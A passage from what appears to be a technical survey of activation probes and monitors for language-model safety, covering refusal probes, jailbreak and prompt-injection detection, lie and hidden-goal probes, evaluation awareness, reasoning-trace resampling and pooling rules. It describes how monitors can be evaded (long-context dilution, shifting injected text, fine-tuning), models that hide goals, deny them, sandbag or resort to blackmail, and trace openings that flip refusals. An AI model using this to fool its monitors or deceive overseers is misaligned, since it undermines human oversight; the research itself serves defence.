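| Llama Guard 4 (separate classifier) | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (separate classifier) | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Inserted header, model continues | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Inserted header, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

In the second-to-last row, the operator lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header and checks for a refusal. This needs no training or access to hidden states, so the researchers could approximate it in Claude Sonnet 4 by adding an assistant message. Claude's refusal rate had fallen below 25 percent after 100 harmful tokens, and the added message raised it to at least 90 percent at all lengths.

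The same GPT model wrote the harmful training answers and the test prefills, and its answers have a recognizable style. Several printed examples open with "Absolutely, here is" and promise exhaustive detail. So the probe might partly be detecting this style rather than harm.

The jailbreak tests address most of this objection because the attacked model writes the harmful answer itself. When run every 25 tokens, the probe reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma-2-9B from 76.5 to 2 percent. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B, where 16 percent of attacks with optimized suffixes still succeeded. These attacks were designed only to make the model comply, so an attacker who also optimized against the probe might do better.

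Fine-tuning can also weaken the probe. After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training, the probe still stopped more than 99 percent of 100-token prefills in Gemma-2-9B. But after only 200 steps, the success rate of the AutoDAN jailbreak rose from 2 percent to 42 percent. A developer who customizes a model would have to test the probe again on both jailbreaks and prefills.

### Does the header reveal a judgement or prompt one?

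Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe the header both as unlocking an assessment the model has already made and as making the model rethink. On the first view, the hidden states of the answer already contain a judgement that the text is harmful, and the model retrieves it at the header. On the second, those states contain only what the text is about, and the model works out at the header that the text is harmful.

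Because of the causal mask, the inserted tokens cannot change any earlier state, so any difference between conversations at the header must come from states that existed before the insertion. This doesn't show that the model had already recognized a request as harmful by then, because the earlier states could contain all the information needed to recognize the harm before the model has used it to do so.

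The comparison of inserted tokens suggests that the model makes a fresh judgement at the header. A line break can attend to the same earlier positions as "assistant" but gives a weaker signal, so the difference must come from what the model computes at the token. In training, the header comes just before the model either answers or refuses, so it is a natural place to assess the conversation. On one prompt in Gemma-2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful answer and rose sharply at the inserted header. But refusal features might stay inactive while other features represent harm.

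Chua and colleagues found signs of harmfulness at the answer's own tokens during two kinds of jailbreak, which supports the other view. The last generated token also represents the answer poorly, since it may be a comma twenty tokens after the dangerous detail. A probe with access to all the answer's tokens would be a fairer comparison.

An attention knockout could help decide between the two. If the header could attend to the answer only from the middle layers on, there would be few layers in which to compute a judgement at the header. A header probe that still worked just after the middle layers would suggest that the judgement was already present at the answer tokens.

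Which view is right makes little difference for stopping harmful answers, but it matters for claims about the model. A high score may mean only that the model recognizes harm when a new turn begins, not that it represented the harm while writing. Recognizing harm also does not guarantee a refusal. In the DeepSeek model, the inserted header was much less effective at restoring refusals, even though the probe detected nearly all the harmful prefills at that position.

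### Harmfulness over several turns

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks very harmful alone. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied how this affects the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three automated attacks. Crescendo begins with innocent questions and escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through fictional characters connected with it, and X-Teaming plans a strategy and then carries it out turn by turn.

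They read two positions, the last token of the attacker's latest message and the marker that closes the turn. To find out where the signal comes from, they gave the models each conversation in four forms:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full context | All turns so far |
| No context | The latest message alone |
| Neutral context | The goal, stated plainly after harmless filler turns |
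| Compressed context | The whole conversation as a single user message |

The researchers computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, and tested them on 100 goals chosen to differ from those pairs. AUROC rose as the attacks progressed, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The directions worked best in the middle and late layers. Removing the conversation history or compressing it into one message generally lowered AUROC, so the latest message does not contain the whole signal.

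Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that the rise may simply be because later messages in an attack are easier to judge. These messages tend to state the harmful aim more openly, so a probe may do better on them even if the model does nothing different with them.

Directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity, and a direction usually worked best on the attack it came from. A monitor trained on one kind of multi-turn attack may therefore be weaker against another, and a monitor trained on single requests may be weaker still.

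Husieva and Alvarez's study is better suited to comparing concepts than positions. They computed the harmfulness directions at the last token of the message and a different direction, which separates successful from failed attacks, at the closing marker. The two kinds of direction were only weakly aligned, but they differ in both concept and position, so the weak alignment could be due to either difference or both. In the abstract, they place the growing separability at the closing marker, which does not match this design.

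Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harm from the model. Their data are consistent with this, but they ran no causal test and describe the analysis as correlational. For example, patching the last token of a late message into an earlier point of the conversation could show whether the harmfulness represented at that token affects the answer.

### Reading the situation instead of the action

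In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three methods that might warn an operator of what a model is about to do, and none did so reliably.

One direction separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000, but it did not predict what the model would do. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where Qwen continued an unsafe answer.

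In another method, probes at the last token of unsafe prefills in Llama-3.1-8B identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six combinations, training probes on one subject area gave no benefit when they were tested on another.

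The third used emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The vectors had recognizable meanings, and steering with them had an effect. But comparisons with directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and weather, weakened the evidence that this effect was specific to emotions.

A probe can score well by recognizing prompts in which bad behaviour is common. Such a probe may still be useful for deciding which conversations to examine, but it does not predict what the model will do in a particular one. A developer can reduce this problem by training the probe on pairs in which the situation is the same and only the model's later action differs.

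### Patching where a probe did not transfer

AI agents read descriptions of the tools they can use, and an attacker who writes such a description can hide an instruction in it. Syed and Yasaei compared this with putting the same instruction in the user's message, using 50 cases for each of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They read and patched the last token of the prompt.

Linear probes for malicious content worked well within each channel (user messages or tool descriptions), with accuracies of 0.87 to 0.99 in Llama and 0.94 to 1.00 in GPT-OSS, but failed when trained on one channel and tested on the other. At layer 64 of Llama's 80 layers, a probe trained on user messages scored 0.50 on tool descriptions, and the reverse scored 0.55. The researchers conclude that the models encode malicious content in a way that linear probes miss and patching reveals. However, the probe results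 suggest that the two channels need different linear directions, which would explain the failure without a nonlinear encoding.

The patching results are also limited. In 44 of the 50 Llama cases, the model began its answer with the same token whether or not the prompt contained the malicious instruction, so a patch could not change that token. Patching the "malicious" state into the harmless prompt at layer 48 or 64 changed the first token in five of the remaining six cases, and the reverse patch restored the harmless token in all six.

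In GPT-OSS, patching the final position restored 0.08 of the output difference at the first layer, rising to 1.00 at the last. Patching this position at the last layer always restores the full difference, so the experiment adds little evidence about whether the model recognizes the attack at this token or only prepares its answer there.

The failed transfer matters more for a monitor because a probe trained on what users write may miss the same instruction in a tool description, even at the same position in the template. The training set has to include examples from every channel through which text can reach the model.

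### Lies, read after a follow-up question

Deception is harder to probe than harm because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Researchers often follow the model's answer with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the reply themselves. They then read the hidden state at the reply's last token. As with the inserted header, the researchers choose the position, and the signal may come from a judgement the question prompts.

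The best-known early result may have overstated how well such probes work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that linear probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent.

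Cooney and colleagues then tested two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. When instructions or pressure in the prompt led models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85. The researchers also fine-tuned 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One reasoned as if the user were female but told the user that it had no information about their gender. On these models, the three detectors fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. The best was a probe trained with the follow-up question already in place.

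Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with 163,016 training transcripts. They scored each case with the reply "Yes" and again with "No", and used the difference to cancel out features of the conversation unrelated to lying. One of their tests, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent a normal job and a hidden side task. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

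The simplest probes read only the last token of the reply, in several layers. More complex ones read every token of the question and reply. In the larger models, the AUROCs of the two kinds of probe were usually within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was an exception, where the single-token linear probe scored 0.89 and those reading every token scored 0.98. Reading one token is thus often nearly enough once a well-chosen question has brought the relevant information there, but the token that works in one model may not be enough in another.

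Adding a follow-up question does not always improve detection. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), it improved detection in Llama models greatly on one of three datasets, slightly on another and not at all on the third, and it made detection worse in Qwen models. The prompts used to train a probe may matter more than the position it reads. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, far more than to how the probes combine tokens.

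### Hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about the goal it had and about goals it did not have, so both the lies and the honest answers were denials. A probe that read the whole follow-up exchange separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 in five models. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 in the two models with secrets about the user's gender, and 0.63 in one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

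These figures don't directly contradict Cooney and colleagues' near-chance results, because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, while AUROC measures only ranking. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each model and kept only lies that were evident from the model's written reasoning, which probably excluded the most doubtful cases.

In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the researchers had removed the written reasoning that could have revealed the answer. A monitor that reads only the text could not distinguish them. The result shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the researchers did not patch or steer those states to test whether the denial depends on it.

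Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the models' probability of admitting a lie with their probability of denying it. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The information the probe reads thus seems to influence the scores for the next token, even if the model still denies its goal.

The signal can also depend on the role the model is playing. The eighth model recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected 94 percent of its false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2 percent when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it is in its role for free users. If so, no choice of token position would reveal the goal in those conversations.

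### A secret word at many positions

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a secret word that it hints at but never says. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) recovers such words by computing how strongly the hidden states favour each word in the vocabulary and averaging over all positions in the model's response. The average does not show which positions encode the word.

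Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) examined every position separately in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used a second language model, trained to describe hidden states in words, rather than a linear probe. It wrote a short explanation of the state at each token. They tested 12 models, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow".

None of the prompts contained any of the three secret words, but the model's own word appeared in the explanations at 12 to 25 percent of prompt positions. Another model's word appeared at no more than 2.8 percent. The models received the same text, so the difference must come from their hidden states. The secret is readable at many positions, but without an intervention we can't tell whether the model's later hints depend on all of them, a few or none.

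The explanations were more localized for prompt injections, where an attacker places an instruction inside text the model is processing. They mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times as often at the injected words as elsewhere in the transcript.

Writing an explanation for every token takes a lot of compute, so Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple model to choose positions using only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the template, the user's message or the answer. On three of four datasets, explaining the best 5 percent of positions was 95.8 percent as successful as explaining all of them. But within each dataset, the threat is always in the same part of the conversation. An attacker who knew which positions an operator reads could put the threat somewhere else.

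### Whether the model is being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during the test than in real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition at the last token of the prompt in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair suggests a real user and the other an evaluator. They then tested whether this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

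The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, which is modest, especially since picking the best of dozens of layers tends to raise the score. In Nemotron-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers but near chance afterwards. Averaging over all tokens made the distinction readable in the middle layers too, so a monitor that read only the last token would have missed it there.

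Heidari and colleagues found some causal evidence by steering four models. Adding the direction made models mention more often that they were being evaluated. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest increase was about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes produced empty answers. This shows that the direction can affect what a model writes, but not that it normally does so at the last prompt token. For individual prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being evaluated, with correlations below 0.19.

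*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports similar limits in a larger set of 35 models. The highest AUROC was 0.86, and the best layer was typically a little before the middle of the network. Changing behaviour required strong steering in several layers at once.

The probes may also detect the recognizable format that benchmarks often have, such as a formal question with numbered options, rather than whether the model is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes trained in the standard way largely follow this format and fail on other prompts. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by computing the direction from matched pairs, but the conversations and benchmark questions in their test still differed in topic, style and length.

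### Personality traits

For traits such as empathy or flattery, researchers usually average activations over the whole response instead of reading one position. They compute a direction as they do for refusal, but from responses the model gave when told to show the trait or its opposite. Anthropic researchers popularized this method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors".

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this method to 240 traits and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53. Both use all tokens of the response. *Persona Matters* (2026) also computes vectors from the last prompt token and from the average over the prompt, but its reported experiments use only the response average, so they don't show whether a single token position would work as well.

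*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tests its vectors by adding them at different strengths and measuring how much of the trait appears. This gives causal evidence about a direction but, as in the refusal experiments, doesn't show at which tokens it matters. A trait such as flattery may be present at nearly every token of an answer or depend on a few words of praise.

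## Resampling and intervening within the reasoning trace

Each token a model writes becomes a new position that every later token can attend to, so a decision may form after the prompt ends. This matters most in reasoning models, which write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different traces and outcomes. The hidden states at the prompt's positions are identical in all runs, so they cannot show which runs will end in a refusal.

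### Cutting a trace and continuing it

To resample a trace, an experimenter cuts it after each sentence in turn, has the model write many new continuations from that point, and records how each one ends. If half the continuations end in refusal when the cut comes after sentence three, and all of them do when it comes after sentence four, then sentence four settled the outcome in that trace. Cutting the trace loses no information, because the model can recompute its hidden states exactly from the text so far.

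Sometimes the model replaces a removed sentence with one that means the same. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only continuations that begin with a different idea:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | S replaced by a different idea) ‖ p(outcome | S kept) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. By this measure, sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation.

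A removed idea can also return later in the trace, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) kept resampling until it stayed away. In a scenario where models sometimes commit blackmail, the paper used 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. So a sentence that sounds like a motive may have little influence on the decision.

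Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a new idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences the model itself produced at the insertion point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An experimenter who writes the insertion by hand may therefore underestimate how much the trace matters.

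### Where reasoning models settle on a refusal

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first tested whether the trace affects refusal at all. They gave four models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces per prompt and sampled five answers from each trace. A language model scored every answer with the StrongREJECT rubric:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

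The refusal rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 overall, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer scores 1. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores, first over all answers to a prompt and then over answers that share a trace.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
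| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the trace had no influence. For example, if 24 answers to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within each of the five traces is 0.08. The stronger evidence comes from prompts where the traces led to opposite outcomes and all the answers from any one trace agreed.

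For the resampling, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose answers had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within a trace. They drew 32 prompts each for the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS, and generated ten continuations from every point where they cut a trace. In the Llama model, the variation in answers fell sharply near the start of the trace, in many cases after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

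The selection leaves out every prompt that a model always refuses or always answers, and GPT-OSS refused most of the prompts. The experiment therefore shows where in the trace the outcome is settled when it depends on the trace, but not how often it does. The contrast between the two models could be explained by their difference in size or in training. The Llama model learned by imitating the traces of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-OSS learned through reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules.

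### One sentence, two outcomes

The researchers tested the first sentence directly by starting the Llama model's trace with different openings and generating 15 continuations from each. For one request about how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards, the average score was 0.98 when the trace began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0 when it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

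Yamaguchi and colleagues list 28 such openings for six prompts and describe them as very similar in meaning, but the openings differ in how they present the request. Nine present it as something that a user or another person "is asking", and all nine scored 0.07 or less. The other 19, most of which take up the request as the model's own task, scored from 0 to 0.99. The model seems much more likely to refuse when its first sentence attributes the request to someone else.

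The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, where the nine scored at most 0.15. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and may have inherited the association from it, but the researchers did not test the openings on DeepSeek-R1.

They also computed refusal directions from two places, the template tokens at the end of the prompt and all tokens of the trace. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, but ablating either one made all four models comply more often. On 24 prompts that every model normally refused, ablating the trace direction raised the Llama model's average score to 0.89, while ablating the template direction raised it to only 0.29. In the other three models, the template direction worked slightly better. Ablating the trace direction also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. The researchers ablated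 each direction at every position, so these results again don't show where the models use it.

### What resampling adds to patching, and what it costs

Patching experiments usually measure the effect on the next token or a short answer. Resampling follows a sentence's effect through hundreds of later sampled tokens, so it can detect an influence that builds up slowly.

Macar and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer through the text of its reasoning trace. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For 40 questions, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace and generated 100 continuations. The longer the part they kept, the more often the model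 gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any sentence. Since the prompt no longer contained the hint, the hint could affect these answers only through the words of the trace.

Resampling can show that a sentence determined the outcome, but not which token's hidden state affects later tokens, or in which layer. An experimenter would have to patch the hidden states within the sentence to identify the token and layer.

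Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A trace of 50 sentences needs 500 continuations at ten per cut, or 5,000 at the 100 that Macar and colleagues used, and a judge has to score every answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that their resampling and opening-sentence experiments took about 50 hours on one A100 GPU. Ten continuations also give only a rough estimate. If a model refuses half the time, the standard error of the estimated refusal rate is about 16 percentage points with ten continuations, compared with 5 with 100.

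### The refusal signal at the start and end of a trace

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring how far each token's hidden states pointed along a set of refusal directions. On harmful prompts, this refusal signal was similar in both groups until the prompt ended. It then dropped in the distilled models at the first generated token, where the reasoning trace begins.

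The drop was measured by how much the gap between the two models widened at that token, relative to the average strength of their signals. This was 189 percent for the Llama pair, 20 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 100 percent for the 14-billion-parameter pair.

Some of the drop may come from the way the distilled models begin to reason, so it may not mean that they are no longer going to refuse. Yang and colleagues derived the directions from attention heads that affect the choice between "I", as in "I'm sorry", and "Sure". The distilled models start nearly every trace with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. In the Llama model, the signal also dropped for harmless prompts.

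The interventions are better evidence that this position matters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set that led to unsafe answers.

| Change | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 49.2 |
| Trace starts with the word "Safety" | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Refusal direction added at the first generated token only | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| Learned token after the prompt | 2.2 | 4.8 |
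| Learned token before the prompt | 41.9 | 64.9 |

The learned token is a vector trained separately for each place to produce safe answers. It worked only at the start of the trace. It was less effective against jailbreaks and increased unnecessary refusals on XSTest from 5 to 12 percent in Llama and from 13 to 37 percent in Qwen.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe for refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning trace. In models with weak safety training, the probe's score rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning and fell abruptly at the template tokens that close the trace. In models with stronger safety training, the score fell little or not at all.

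The two findings can both be true, since a signal could drop at the first token, recover during the reasoning and drop again before the answer. But the groups used different measures, so the curves are not directly comparable. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score in mid-trace may mean the model recognizes harm rather than intends to refuse. A low score at the closing tokens is expected if the model is going to comply, because it is about to start its answer.

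Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small group of attention heads. Disabling about 3 percent of heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10 percent. They selected the heads by their output at the closing tokens but disabled them at every position, so the heads may also have had an effect earlier in the trace.

### Line breaks that carry a suggestion

The tokens that carry an influence through a trace don't have to be meaningful words. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge whether a personal story's author was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent in a distilled DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 sampled responses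 per model found that only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek mentioned the suggestion.

The researchers kept the response text fixed and copied hidden states between runs with and without the suggestion. They did this at the question that followed the suggestion, at the filler tokens in the response, or at both. The filler tokens were line breaks and indentation in Gemma, and line breaks and punctuation in DeepSeek. The researchers then measured how much of the difference in next-token probabilities this patching removed.

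Patching the filler alone removed 11.4 percent in Gemma, and patching the question alone removed 11.3 percent in DeepSeek. Patching both removed 16.2 percent in Gemma and 19.3 percent in DeepSeek. These effects were roughly two to eight times as large as the effects of patching the same number of random tokens.

The filler positions therefore carried some information about the user's opinion that affected the model's wording. In one example, patching the question and filler to remove the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". But more than 80 percent of the difference remained, so most of the influence took other routes. The experiment concerned a user's opinion, and refusal may depend on different positions.

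### When writing order and position come apart

The models discussed so far write the answer in order, so an experimenter cannot tell whether the first token matters because it is written early or because it comes first in the answer. Diffusion language models can separate the two because they can fill in an answer in any order. They start with an answer made up entirely of blanks, and at each step they predict every position and fill in some of the blanks.

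Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Both predicted the refusal words "sorry" and "can't" mostly in the first 8 percent of steps and the first 2 to 8 percent of positions. The researchers then inserted a sentence before the first step, at different places in a 128-token answer. They used a refusal for the base models, which lack safety training, and "Sure, here are the following steps:" for the safety-trained versions. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to unsafe answers.

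| Model and inserted sentence | None | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA safety-trained, compliance | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream safety-trained, compliance | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

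All the sentences were in place equally early, so the differences within each row come from their position in the answer. Insertions at the start had the largest effect. A sentence inserted three quarters of the way through still changed many outcomes in LLaDA but had little effect in Dream.

A second experiment varied the step at which the model fixed a refusal word. In the base models, the benefit had largely disappeared after step 8. This experiment separates time from position less cleanly, because by then the model may have filled the front positions, leaving only later ones for the refusal word.

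Reading the state at a single step would mislead a monitor. In LLaDA, refusal words became the top prediction at some point in 98 percent of the runs that ended in unsafe answers and in every run that ended safely. The signal lasted an average of 7 steps in the unsafe runs and 21 in the safe ones.

### A monitor that stops at the end of the prompt

When the outcome depends on the reasoning trace, a monitor at the end of the prompt can at best estimate the probability of a refusal. For one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompts, two of the five traces always led to harmful answers and the other three never did. Such a monitor would give all five traces the same score. The monitor can still be right every time on prompts that a model always refuses.

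A model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used a second model to describe Gemma-3-27B's hidden states in words, token by token, for 20 unsafe and 20 harmless medical requests. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. The descriptions mentioned a safety concern before the answer began in 11 of the 14 refused cases, in all 6 cases where Gemma complied, and in none of the harmless ones. A safety concern in the descriptions therefore indicated that a request was unsafe, but did not predict whether Gemma would refuse it.

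Descriptions of an intention to refuse appeared during the prompt in 5 of the 14 refused cases, and during the answer in all 14. They never appeared in the 6 cases where Gemma complied. Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form only once the model starts writing. But they always used Gemma's most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether it would refuse. They measured when the refusal becomes readable in one layer, and 20 unsafe requests are too few to rule out an earlier sign.

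An operator who wants to screen requests can therefore stop monitoring at the end of the prompt, but one who wants to know whether the model will comply has to continue into the reasoning trace. In the distilled Llama model, a reading after the first sentence of the trace would often be late enough. In GPT-OSS, the outcome can remain undecided much longer, so the operator would need repeated readings, perhaps at headers inserted into the trace.

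## Monitors that pool over many positions

A monitor that reads the hidden state at every token of a prompt, reasoning trace or answer produces thousands of scores, but the operator has to make one decision, such as whether to block the answer. A pooling rule combines the scores into one number. SALO, for example, keeps the highest response of each of its filters. Studies disagree about which rule works best, largely because they test the rules on texts of very different lengths.

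### Seven pooling rules

A linear probe scores the hidden state hₜ at position t as sₜ = w · hₜ + b. The table shows how each rule turns the scores of a text with n tokens into one number.

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | the largest mₜ, where mₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of k neighbouring scores |
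| Softmax weighting | Σ aₜ sₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) |
| Attention weighting | Σ aₜ sₜ, where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) |

With α = 0.5, the EMA is halfway between the current score and the previous average, so a token's influence halves with each token that follows. Softmax weighting gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. A high temperature φ brings the result close to the mean, and a low one close to the maximum. In attention weighting, a second learned vector q sets the weights, so a token can have a large weight even if its score is low.

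### How a long text hides a short passage

Suppose a 20-token passage in the middle of a text is a dangerous request. Each of its tokens scores +6, every other token in the text scores −1, and a monitor raises an alarm if the pooled score is above 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 6 − 80)/100 = 0.4, so a monitor that uses the mean raises an alarm. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mean is (20 × 6 − 9,980)/10,000, or about −0.99, so the same monitor misses the passage. The maximum is 6 in both texts, so a monitor that uses the maximum raises an alarm in both.

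The table extends the example to other rules, with α = 0.5, a rolling window of 10 tokens and a temperature of 1. The last column shows a harmless 10,000-token text in which the probe mistakenly scores one token +6.

| Rule | Passage in 100 tokens | In 10,000 | In 1,000,000 | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| EMA | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
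| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Softmax weighting | 5.97 | 3.81 | −0.85 | −0.31 |

Softmax weighting gives each token in the passage about 1,100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The passage therefore outweighs the ordinary tokens in a text of 10,000 tokens, but they outweigh it beyond about 130,000 tokens. Attention weighting has the same limit, unless q weights the passage even more heavily.

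Prompts of this length are realistic for a model that reads whole code repositories. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or between repositories. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
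|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| EMA | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes detected most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. On long inputs, the attention probe missed 88 percent of attacks and flagged almost no harmless prompts, as expected from dilution. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' statement that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs.

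Comparing the mean probe with the EMA probe shows that the pooling rule caused most of these misses, because the two are trained identically and differ only in how they combine the scores afterwards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic made the same comparison in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), on prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They also compared each probe with separate classifier models of different sizes. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6 percent as much compute as the monitored model. The EMA probe did better than a classifier that uses 2 percent as much compute as the monitored model, but worse than one that uses 9 percent.

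### The price of taking the maximum

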